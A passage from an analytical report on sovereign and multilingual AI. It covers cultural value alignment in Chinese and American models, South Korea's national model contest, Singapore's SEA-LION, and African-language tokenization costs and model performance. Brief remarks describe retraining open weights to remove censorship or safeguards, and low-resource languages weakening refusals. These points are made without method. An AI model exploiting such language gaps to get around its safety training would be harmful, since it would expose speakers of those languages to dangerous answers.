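Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the culture of the country where they were made. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, an online debate site. For example, the American models generally supported banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended not to. The researchers scored the answers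 on six cultural dimensions devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as acceptance of unequal power. On all six, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do.

However, that comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had answered differently. If the groups agreed on 90 of 100 statements, the result would reflect only the other ten. The same four model families also labeled what each statement said about culture. Human checkers found those labels reasonable, but the checkers came from the United States and Europe.

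The two findings are compatible because Chinese models can be a little more deferential than American ones while both remain closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The small interaction (0.03) is consistent with this. Whether a Chinese model suits Chinese users depends more on how closely it matches Chinese people than on how much it differs from GPT.

An earlier comparison by Xuelin Liu and colleagues, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, found that two Chinese models were collectivist and two American models were individualist. Its only human sample was 30 Chinese university students.

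All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Wightman and colleagues included DeepSeek V4, from 2026, but compared it with Europeans and Israelis. A newer Chinese model might do better, especially if its developer used more Chinese text or Chinese raters. The 2026 rules give developers no strong new reason to do so.

### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published the weights of models that cost a great deal to train. They probably did so partly because many foreign businesses won't send their data to a server in China, but may still use a Chinese model on their own machines or on a local provider's, as customers of Sarvam can in India. American export controls also limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and customers who run the model themselves supply their own chips.

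Publishing a model's weights has other commercial benefits. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a lead based on secrecy doesn't last, and that openness wins respect and helps attract talented people. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring it paying customers. A company that is behind the American leaders can also use free weights to win users who would otherwise pay OpenAI or Anthropic. None of these motives requires the company to care which values its model spreads.

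When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, the required values are released with them. The 2023 rules cover services for the mainland public, so a company could in principle train a separate version for foreigners without the political training, but that would cost extra and might be awkward in China. The national standard defines a model's content as its direct output, before any further processing, so a company can't rely on a filter to reach the 90% pass rate and has to train compliance into the weights. The released weights don't include the keyword filters on the company's own website.

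Foreign users can remove some of the required values by retraining open Chinese models. In February 2025 Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, acknowledges that users of open models can remove or weaken safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy.

Perplexity knew what to look for because the refusals were conspicuous and embarrassing. A leaning in advice about divorce or discipline is much harder to notice, and anyone adapting a model has to measure it before paying to change it. Developers elsewhere in Asia who build on Chinese weights face the same problem. Haslett and colleagues suggest that AI could become a new way to export American liberal norms, and Chinese companies may be exporting some of them.

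## South Korea and Singapore: building a national model or adapting one

South Korea spends public money on a contest in which domestic companies train their own models and the government drops the weaker teams. Singapore spends it on SEA-LION, a project that takes foreign models with open weights and trains them further in several Southeast Asian languages. The Korean teams choose their own pretraining text, while SEA-LION starts with whatever values Google, Alibaba or Nvidia left in the model. Both governments have judged their models mainly on ability, and neither has shown that its models give the advice its people would want.

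### South Korea's contest

South Korea's interest in national models stems partly from GPT-4 describing the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. The South Korean government says there is no dispute. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, write that this answer sparked Korean efforts to build models that reflect the national view. Koreans objected to the answer's position on Dokdo, so improving the model's Korean would not have solved the problem.

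The government launched its contest in June 2025. It wanted a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). It chose five teams and supplied them with chips. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that support rose from around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. The science ministry values the second-half support at 40 billion won per team (about $30 million), based on the cost of renting the chips for six months. The total for the three remaining teams is 120 billion won, according to the ministry briefing reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

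The government has held two elimination rounds. In January 2026 it cut the teams led by Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's biggest search company, and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. It then let in a startup called Motif Technologies, but cut it in August. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists the full scores, which the ministry published after Motif asked for them.

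| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from a global index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and 15 from tests by a Korean government agency. Motif earned 11.9 points on the global index, and SK Telecom earned 8.8. The ministry said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Motif was eliminated even though the contest was meant to catch up with the world's best models and its model had come closest. The ministry explained that Motif's model was behind on usability and readiness for practical applications, which carried substantial weight in the 75 points that did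 not come from the global index.

Some Korean academics want the contest to depend less on general benchmarks. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argues in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) that a sovereign model has to suit Korea's language, culture, factories and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would limit indexes like Artificial Analysis's to 20% or 30% of the score, because a higher share would mean spending the national budget on improving a foreign leaderboard ranking. Artificial Analysis's index already counted for 25 of the 100 points in August.

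By October the government had accepted that foreign models were improving too fast for its original plan. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes a second program, for frontier models, that will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). That is almost 40 times the value of the chips for the contest's third stage. The contest will continue, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February.

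The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that 1,000 chips per team could not close the gap and that private investors would have to match the government's money. He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies but said South Korea could aim for models nearly as good as China's best, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker whom Nam quotes, rejected the argument that circumstances had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

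### Korean weights and Korean values

The contest requires models to be built in Korea, and in January the teams argued about what counted. Naver's model processed images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry let teams borrow published designs but expected them to train the weights themselves, and it ruled that Naver's model did not qualify.

This rule is a reasonable test of whether a company can build a model without foreign help, but it doesn't reliably show whose values the model has. An image-processing component has little influence on what a chatbot tells a woman whose parents dislike her fiancé. Training text written by a foreign chatbot could influence that advice much more, and a team could use such text while training every weight itself. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment, smaller models picked up a larger model's bias by learning from its output.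 A Korean team also needs a lot of foreign web text to match foreign models at science and programming.

The published scores don't measure values either. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management and SK Telecom's for mathematics and Korean. Experts and users judged how useful the models were. A model could do well on all these criteria and still give typically American advice about marriage, as Chinese models did in Haslett and colleagues' comparison.

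The ministry did ask ordinary Koreans to rate the models. About 1,400 people applied, officials drew 200 of them at random, and 185 completed the evaluation. Their ratings counted for 10 of the 100 points and, according to Ryu, made no difference to which team was cut. People who volunteer to test AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than other Koreans, so the panel doesn't represent the country. But it was about as large as the Korean group in Yao and colleagues' study of values, so the ministry could ask its next panel similar questions at little extra cost.

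Dokdo is an easier test than most, because the government and most of the public agree on the answer. Koreans disagree much more about feminism, military service and how to deal with North Korea. A national model needs a way to handle those disagreements, which training it in Seoul doesn't provide.

### Singapore's changing base models

AI Singapore, a national research program founded in 2017, develops the SEA-LION language models with money from the National Research Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator. In December 2023, Singapore announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for a national language-model program that includes SEA-LION. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models, which were small, from scratch and has adapted foreign models ever since.

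| SEA-LION version | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | none | none |
| v2 | Llama 3 | Meta |
| v3 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | Meta and Google |
| v4 (2025) | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | Google and Alibaba |
| v4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6 | Alibaba |
| v4.8 (September 2026) | Nemotron 3 | Nvidia |

AI Singapore made these choices for practical reasons. According to *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the team chose Gemma 2 because it scored best on multilingual tests, and added Llama to show their method also worked on a weaker model. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* also mentions Gemma's vocabulary and its performance for its size. The team chose Gemma 3 for the next version because it could process images and long documents, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*.

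Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages. Leslie Teo, who runs AI products at AI Singapore, told Computer Weekly that the partnership with Alibaba would give the region AI that is "open, affordable and locally relevant". The developers of the base models benefit too. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, treats the move from Llama to Qwen as part of a contest between American and Chinese companies for customers in Singapore. AI Singapore can exploit this contest by switching to whichever open model suits it best.

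Adapting a model takes very little computing. The figures in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) imply that the final training of the larger model took under 9,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). A Korean team with 1,000 chips has about 4.4 million GPU-hours in six months, roughly 500 times as many. The comparison overstates Singapore's advantage, because the Korean figure also covers experiments and failed attempts, the chips differ, and Nvidia had already paid to pretrain Nemotron. But Singapore doesn't have to pay for that pretraining, which is the main reason to adapt someone else's model.

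The adapted models score well, at least on AI Singapore's own test, SEA-HELM. AI Singapore builds the test with native speakers and writes most of the questions directly in the languages being tested. Tech Edition (2025) reported in November that the Qwen version of v4 ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The next table compares the larger v4.8 model with the Nemotron model it is based on. AI Singapore adjusts the scores for guessing, so a score of 0 is no better than chance.

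| Language | All tests, Nemotron | All tests, SEA-LION | Culture, Nemotron | Culture, SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 67.9 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 71.7 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 35.5 | 50.8 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 18.8 | 47.5 |
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 37.7 |

The model improved in every language, and it improved most where Nemotron was weakest. The culture scores rose much more than the overall scores in Indonesian, Malay and Filipino, which Nemotron already handled well. The smaller v4.8 model had less success. It was still no better than chance on Burmese culture, and it scored slightly lower on Thai culture than the model it came from.

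### Who teaches SEA-LION its values

Native speakers write some of SEA-LION's training material and help design its tests, but other AI models write most of the example answers in regional languages. Ng and colleagues used 7.3 million examples in the second stage of v3's post-training, including 5 million generated by Gemma and Qwen models. They then trained the model on regional preference data. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* describes a simpler process for v4.5, which learned by imitating a larger Qwen model and then had its weights merged with those of other models.

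AI Singapore trained SEA-LION v4.8 using a larger Nemotron model as a teacher. The model in training writes a reply, and training moves its word choices at each point towards those the teacher would have made. This can teach SEA-LION to write much better Burmese, but it also moves SEA-LION towards the advice the teacher would give. If a woman in Yangon asks in Burmese whether she should leave her husband, the teacher's views on marriage will have helped shape the answer, and nobody in Myanmar has to approve those views.

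One SEA-HELM test, KALAHI, comes close to measuring values. Native speakers in the Philippines helped write situations that Filipinos might face and culturally appropriate responses to them. In the latest version, models write their own responses, and another AI model grades them against criteria for each situation. But KALAHI covers only Filipino, and its list of appropriate responses can't show how many Filipinos would disagree with them. Another part of SEA-HELM checks whether models recognize culturally inappropriate requests.

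AI Singapore warns that SEA-LION v4.5 "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety training. A Thai bank that builds a helpline on SEA-LION therefore needs to write its own rules for the model's conduct. The bank also needs to find out how the model behaves without those rules, and this behavior may change when AI Singapore replaces the base model.

Ng and colleagues trained the two v3 models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, on largely the same regional data. Anyone could ask both models about family, religion and authority to test how much that data changed their values. If their answers still differed as much as those of the original models, the regional data would have had little effect. This is quite possible, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama kept different preferences after identical training.

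The Qwen versions also need a political test. Alibaba must train its models to comply with Chinese law, and Vietnam and the Philippines both dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. If SEA-LION gave a Filipino student Beijing's account of who owns a reef, Singapore would have imported a problem like the one Dokdo caused in Korea. Qwen's tendency toward American views on private morality may be harder to spot.

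### Whether domestic models know their country better

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Seoul National University tested the common assumption that a country's own models understand it best. They compared ten models on multiple-choice questions about the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway, using between 100 and 227 questions per country from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not a main holiday of the Joseon dynasty.

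GPT-4o got 87.6% of the Korean questions right, while Naver's HyperClovaX got 71.7%. HyperClovaX did much better than the large French model (57.2%) and the large Chinese one (55.9%). Among the small models, LG's was the best at Korean, with 44.8%. Having a Korean developer therefore seemed to help among comparable models, but not enough to beat OpenAI. China was the only country apart from the United States where a domestic model came first, with Qwen beating GPT-4o by 85.3% to 81.7%.

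Two models adapted from Llama showed no clear gain in knowledge over the original. The Thai model Typhoon scored 45.8% on the Thai questions and the Swedish institute's Nordic model scored 61.4% on the Norwegian ones. Both scores were about one point below the original Llama's, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. SEA-LION's better results suggest that success depends on the data, the training and the size of the model, so neither building a model nor adapting one can be ruled out.

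The researchers also asked 15 native speakers to rate the models' writing from 1 to 5. For answers to questions about Korean customs, the raters gave GPT-4o 4.8 for fitting Korean norms and HyperClovaX 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. The Korean scores for that task are all multiples of a third, which suggests that there were three Korean raters. If so, one extra point from one rater could explain the gap. The study also found that many domestic models were easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than leading global models.

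The exams tested knowledge, so they don't show that GPT-4o's values were more Korean than HyperClovaX's. Both models are also old now, and Naver has left the contest. In 2026 the ministry said that the gap between Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round, and Motif's tenth place supports this for general ability. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's new model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, and scores an average of 32 percentage points higher on 14 benchmarks. It is still unclear whether any Korean model now knows Korea better than the latest GPT or Claude, because the published results on Korean tests compare the four teams only with one another.

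### Why pay for a model that scores lower?

Even a weaker domestic model can give a government more control. If a Korean ministry dislikes an answer about Dokdo or pensions, it can ask LG to change the training data, whereas OpenAI decides for itself what to change for Korea. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argues that industry doesn't always need the most capable model, and that cost, speed, security and specialization matter too. For example, a hospital doesn't need the most capable model to sort insurance claims.

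Another reason is continuity of supply, since a foreign company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or come under pressure from its own government. Open weights protect Singapore against part of this risk, because nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded, but they don't guarantee access to the next one. If Alibaba and Nvidia stopped publishing their best weights, SEA-LION would gradually fall behind, while South Korea would at least have people who know how to pretrain a model.

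The contest has helped to train those people. An industry official who criticized the contest in Nam's report still credited it with expanding the pool of talent. Motif, with a small research staff, produced one of the ten best models in the world, which would have seemed unlikely when the contest began. Singapore's researchers learn a lot about adapting models and testing them in different languages, but much less about pretraining large models.

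Skills and a working model can also help a government bargain with foreign companies, as long as those companies believe it might switch. This is the weakest part of the case. The Emirates has its own models and still wanted a version of ChatGPT. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects that if the new program produces a frontier model, Korean companies and public bodies will choose it over the contest's winners. They could just as easily choose an American or Chinese model. A model with regular users threatens OpenAI more than one that only wins contests, so Upstage may have the best answer to this problem. It is putting its model into Daum, a web portal that many Koreans already use.

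Domestic control also has limits. Yew and colleagues warn that companies now sell "sovereignty" to governments as a product, and cite a critic who thinks such offers can hide dependence on American firms. South Korea trains its national models on Nvidia's chips, and Singapore's latest model originally came from Nvidia. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, but the government's main support for the contest is still American hardware.

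South Korea's new target makes the argument about values more important. If its frontier program succeeds, the country will have a model about as capable as the best Chinese ones, some of which anyone can already download for free. Apart from security and skills, the extra money buys the freedom to decide what the model learns. That freedom is worth a lot if the government uses it to find out what Koreans want from a model. But if the winning team trains on the usual web text and the output of foreign chatbots, South Korea could spend trillions of won on a model with much the same defaults as those chatbots.

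### What pooling does to smaller populations

Southeast Asia has several populations that would struggle to pay for a model of their own. SEA-LION lets them share one, which lowers the fixed cost of alignment for each. Suppose it costs $3 million to adapt a model to one population, of which $2 million pays for software and expertise that others can reuse, and $1 million for local data, raters and tests. These figures are invented. With k populations in the pool,

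cost per population = $2 million / k + $1 million

If seven populations join, the cost falls to about $1.3 million each. It never falls below $1 million, no matter how many join, because each population needs its own raters. Thai raters, for example, can't judge advice for Cambodians.

Burmese speakers have gained from the pool. In v4.8's post-training, AI Singapore used equal amounts of example data for each language, so Burmese got as much as Indonesian, which has several times as many speakers. Burmese also has its own tests now. Yet the overall Burmese score of 31.4 is less than half the Indonesian score, and a company would be unlikely to accept that for a product in a rich country.

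Speakers of Khmer and Lao have fared worse. SEA-LION v3 officially supported 11 languages, including both. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that AI Singapore trained the Gemma version of v4 on the same 11, using about 500 billion tokens, but trained the Qwen version on only seven, using about 100 billion. The Qwen version's training left out Khmer and Lao, as well as English and Chinese, which Qwen already handled well.

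Both languages returned in v4.8's training data, mostly as translations to and from English, and with a much lower weight than Burmese or Malay. The test results still don't include them. Nemotron's list of tokens also suits them badly. In the smaller model, a text in Khmer, Lao or Tamil takes about five times as many tokens as in an earlier SEA-LION model. AI Singapore thinks more training data may not make up for this. It kept the list because changing it would have meant altering parts of the pretrained model. OpenAI was building a new model, so it was able to change its list after talking to Miðeind.

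Tamil has the same technical problem as Khmer and Lao, but AI Singapore has kept it among the main languages throughout. Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, and its tens of millions of speakers in India have produced plenty of text. Laos has more than seven million people, but they don't pay for SEA-LION and can't vote for the Singaporean government, which does. A pool run by one country's government will probably prioritize that country's languages, even if its staff want to serve the whole region.

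Southeast Asian countries can share software more easily than they can agree on values. Most Thais are Buddhist, most Indonesians Muslim and most Filipinos Catholic. If a woman asks in English whether she may marry outside her religion, SEA-LION has to either infer which country's expectations apply or use one set of defaults for everyone. Training on a mixture of regional data could produce an averaged answer that few people in any of these countries would recognize as their own view. The language of a question gives some indication of the country, but Malay is spoken in both Malaysia and Singapore, which have different laws on interfaith marriage.

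Small states could gain more say by organizing the pool together. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an *AI Playbook for Small States* for a group of 108 countries, and Yew and colleagues interpret it as a plan for countries to combine their demand and talent. If Laos and Cambodia helped govern a shared project, they could insist on tests in their own languages before the project adopted a new base model. They would also have to contribute money or people, as Iceland did.

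Larger countries have less need for a pool. In October 2026 the Indonesian technology company GoTo released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). Indonesia has about 280 million people, a home market large enough to justify the expense. Laos has no company of GoTo's size, and its people will probably depend on what Singapore or a foreign developer decides to include.

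## African languages: many speakers, little data and little money

Nigeria has more than 220 million people, and Yoruba alone has over a hundred times as many speakers as Icelandic. But most Nigerians can spend very little on AI, and much of the country's public life is written in English. The government has backed a national model, but it is small and works poorly in Yoruba. AI works better in Swahili, the main shared language of East Africa, apparently because people have written more in it.

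### How the shortages reinforce one another

In 2024 Nigeria set its minimum wage at 70,000 naira a month, about $51 at the exchange rate of June 2026. A chatbot subscription at the Indian price of just under $5 a month would cost almost a tenth of that. Many Nigerians who can afford one also read English well and would probably keep paying even if the chatbot wrote bad Yoruba. In the cost model, m is therefore tiny for most of the population, and d is small for the people who pay.

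Yoruba text is scarce because Nigerian courts, universities and most newspapers use English, so educated Yoruba speakers do much of their writing in it. Tanzania and Kenya use Swahili far more in government and the press. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the amount of data available for a language often depends on who had money and technology in the past. Easily available data covers only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages.

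A lack of computing power makes the shortage of text harder to fix. For researchers in Africa, even testing existing models is expensive, and training new ones costs far more. Developers elsewhere save money by having a strong model write example answers and another model grade them. Both shortcuts work worse in languages the models handle poorly, so languages that already have good models also get cheap new data first. In Aya, a project by the AI company Cohere to cover 101 languages, organizers had to cut some meetings short because volunteers lost electricity or their internet connection.

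When a model is weak in Yoruba, people have a reason to use English instead, which leaves the company with few Yoruba conversations to learn from and little sign of demand. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an opinion article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that market forces haven't funded AI work on languages like Swahili and Burmese and are unlikely to. India is a partial counterexample, but OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to expect a huge market there.

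### Why a Yoruba message costs more

Companies that build apps on someone else's model usually pay for each token, or piece of text, that the model reads and writes. Developers commonly build the list of tokens by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. English dominates the sample, so common English words become single tokens, while many Yoruba words remain split into several.

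*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted tokens in about 1,000 sentences translated into each language. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English took 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64, Igbo 1.73, Swahili 1.87 and Yoruba 2.26. Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English, needed only 3% more tokens per word than English in a separate set of news articles.

Suppose a Nigerian bank's helpline handles a million exchanges a month, each with a 100-word question and a 100-word reply. In English, that is 122 million tokens in each direction. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The monthly bill is therefore

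122 × $2 + 122 × $10 = $1,464

GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much, at $8 and $40. The table applies Somide's ratios to both models and includes Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script.

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Monthly bill, Sol | Monthly bill, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $1,500 | $5,900 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1.03 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | $2,000 | $7,900 |
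| Igbo | 1.42 | $2,100 | $8,300 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | $2,300 | $9,000 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | $2,700 | $10,800 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | $10,800 | $43,100 |

These figures are rough. They are based on how GPT-5 splits text, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that GPT-6.2 splits it the same way. They also leave out any text the model writes while reasoning. Finally, they compare languages per word, although the same message can take more words in one language than in another. The Swahili word *ninakupenda*, for example, means "I love you". If a tokenizer split it into four tokens, Swahili would look four times as expensive per word as English, but the whole message would take four tokens in Swahili and three in English.

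The cost of a whole message depends on both things:

cost ratio = (ratio of tokens per word) × (ratio of words per message)

The second factor may raise the cost of using Yoruba further. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared whole texts with the same content, using 120 programming questions. On the same OpenAI tokenizer, the Yoruba versions took 2.37 times as many tokens as the English ones. The unusual subject may explain part of the difference from Somide's 1.85, and Roy and colleagues treat their Yoruba result as exploratory. At 2.37, the bank's Sol bill would be about $3,500.

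Somide says the extra cost can decide whether a product is viable. That is plausible for Amharic but less so for Hausa or Yoruba. A bank that has a million customer conversations a month can probably afford another $1,200 for Yoruba, and it would save far more by choosing Sol over Astra. The exchange rate matters as much as the tokenizer. A dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,361 in June 2026, so a bill that stayed the same in dollars rose by 51% in naira, which is more than the entire extra cost for Hausa.

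People who use a free chatbot don't pay by the token, but the company still pays for the computation. A Yoruba conversation therefore costs the company more than an English one without bringing in more money, which lowers the margin m further. The user also waits longer for each reply, and a long conversation fills the model's context window sooner.

### Whether newer tokenizers have closed the gap

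The gap has narrowed for the main Nigerian languages. Somide's comparison covers the tokenizers of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Gemma 4, a recent open model from Google. It also includes N'Ko, a script that some West Africans use for Bambara and related languages. The figures are again tokens per word relative to English.

| Language or script | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
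| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.73 |

GPT-5's longer list of tokens cut the number of extra tokens needed for Hausa by about half. Gemma 4 needs slightly more tokens than GPT-5 for both Nigerian languages but only a third as many per word for Amharic, probably because Google included many more pieces of Ethiopian script. Their longer lists made almost no difference to N'Ko. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has a shorter list but gets N'Ko down to 5.96 tokens per word, apparently because its list covers at least part of the script. So the penalty comes largely from what developers put on the list, and they can reduce it when they build a new model.

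A newer tokenizer isn't always cheaper. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer could turn the same input into up to 35% more tokens, as Willison reports in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*. If English text takes more tokens and Yoruba text doesn't, the ratio of Yoruba to English tokens falls, but processing Yoruba doesn't get cheaper. Somide left Claude and Gemini out of the main comparison because their developers don't publish the tokenizers, and *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) measured the latest Claude generation's tokenizer only for French and Chinese. A Nigerian company can count the tokens in its own messages before it chooses a model, but it can't inspect an unpublished tokenizer's list of tokens.

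### How well the models perform

*AfroBench* (2023) is a collection of tests in 64 African languages, ranging from text classification to mathematics. Somide reports how GPT-4o (2024) scored on three of these tests: answering school and professional exam questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and solving arithmetic word problems.

| Language | Exam questions | Sentence logic | Arithmetic | Average |
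|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 76.8% | 71.5% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 67.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Yoruba | 61.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| Igbo | 65.4% | 68.2% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| Wolof | 34.8% | 52.7% | 23.6% | 37.0% |

Somide found almost no relationship between token counts and accuracy across 15 languages. Wolof, the main language of Senegal, uses fewer tokens per word than Yoruba, but GPT-4o could barely do arithmetic in it. Amharic uses several times as many tokens per word as either, and accuracy in it averaged 59.3%. Somide thinks the amount of training text matters more than token counts.

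*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested ten models on translated exam questions in 16 African languages and concluded that each extra token per word went with a loss of up to 18 percentage points in accuracy. But the link held up after correction for multiple comparisons in only 12 of the 50 combinations of model and subject, and in none of the five that involved GPT-4o. The paper also acknowledges that languages with little training text tend to get poor tokenization, so its data can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text. A tokenizer that splits Yoruba into fewer tokens may therefore not be enough to give Yoruba speakers better answers.

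On average, models scored 30 points lower in the African languages tested than in English. Two models that reasoned before answering, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, narrowed the gap, gaining 8 to 12 points in the African languages. Current frontier models generally reason too, and they are much stronger than any of the ten models tested, so the gap is probably smaller than 30 points for GPT-6.2. Its size is uncertain, especially for Wolof, because reasoning can't make up for words a model has hardly seen.

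These tests also cover only a narrow part of life. Lundin and colleagues tested subjects such as geography, economics and international law, with questions translated from English. A model could answer every question correctly in Igbo and still misunderstand a dispute over a family's land in Anambra.

### What is known about values

In the 2026 audit of personal dilemmas, the models' advice was too individualist by the widest margin for Nigeria. If that holds in everyday use, a Nigerian who asks whether to put a cousin's school fees before her own savings is more likely than an American to get advice her family would find selfish.

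Few other African countries have even this much evidence. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covered eight of the continent's 54 countries, including Nigeria and Kenya but not Tanzania or Senegal. A researcher checking a model's advice for Senegalese users has no current answers from that survey to compare it with.

The survey also interviewed only a little over 1,000 people in Nigeria, a small sample for such a divided country. If a fifth of them came from one ethnic group, the margin of error for that group would be about seven percentage points, and splitting the group into Christians and Muslims would widen it. If a woman's husband plans to marry a second wife, her relatives in mostly Muslim Kano may accept his right to do so and argue about whether he is treating her fairly. A Catholic family in Enugu would probably call it a betrayal. One averaged answer would suit neither woman,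 as in Southeast Asia.

Africans are also scarce among the people who rate models' answers. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues recruited in an African country. In the 2018 count of Mechanical Turk workers, only 9% lived outside the United States and India. Frontier companies publish little about where their current raters live.

### Why safeguards are weaker

A model should refuse to help someone hurt a neighbor whether the request is in Hausa or English, and differences in local values don't change that. Companies teach models to refuse mainly through post-training, and Peppin and colleagues report that the data for that stage is almost entirely in English. This training carries over less well to languages the model handles poorly. Companies also test safety mostly in English, and the AI systems that help them grade answers are less reliable in languages with little data.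 A failure in Hausa can therefore go unnoticed for longer.

Peppin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and others in which GPT-4 gave both harmful and irrelevant answers more often in lower-resource languages. Most people who get such answers did nothing to provoke them. For example, a farmer who asks in Hausa how to store pesticide may get a dangerous reply because the model misread the question. Other people exploit the weakness, and the harm they do extends beyond Hausa speakers.

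The experiment used GPT-4, so it can't show how large the gap is now. Better understanding of Hausa should help a newer model recognize a dangerous request, but it also makes any harmful answer more useful. Greater fluency could therefore raise the risk if safety training lags. Companies haven't been under much pressure to measure the gap. Sixteen signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but according to Peppin and colleagues, those commitments didn't explicitly address safety across languages.

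### Nigeria's own model

The Nigerian government worked with Awarri, a Lagos startup, to build a model that could understand how Nigerians speak. TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025) describes how thousands of people recorded their voices in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and other languages on Awarri's website, with support from a government technical training program. The result, N-ATLaS, came out in September 2025, about 17 months after the government announced it. It consists of four speech-recognition models and one text model.

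Awarri's *N-ATLaS-LLM* documents the text model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Awarri trained it on about 392 million tokens of example conversations, roughly 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba and 318,000 in English. Iceland gave OpenAI more than ten times as much text. However, OpenAI could use raw text, while Awarri needed questions with answers, which are harder to get. Awarri's documentation doesn't give a budget.

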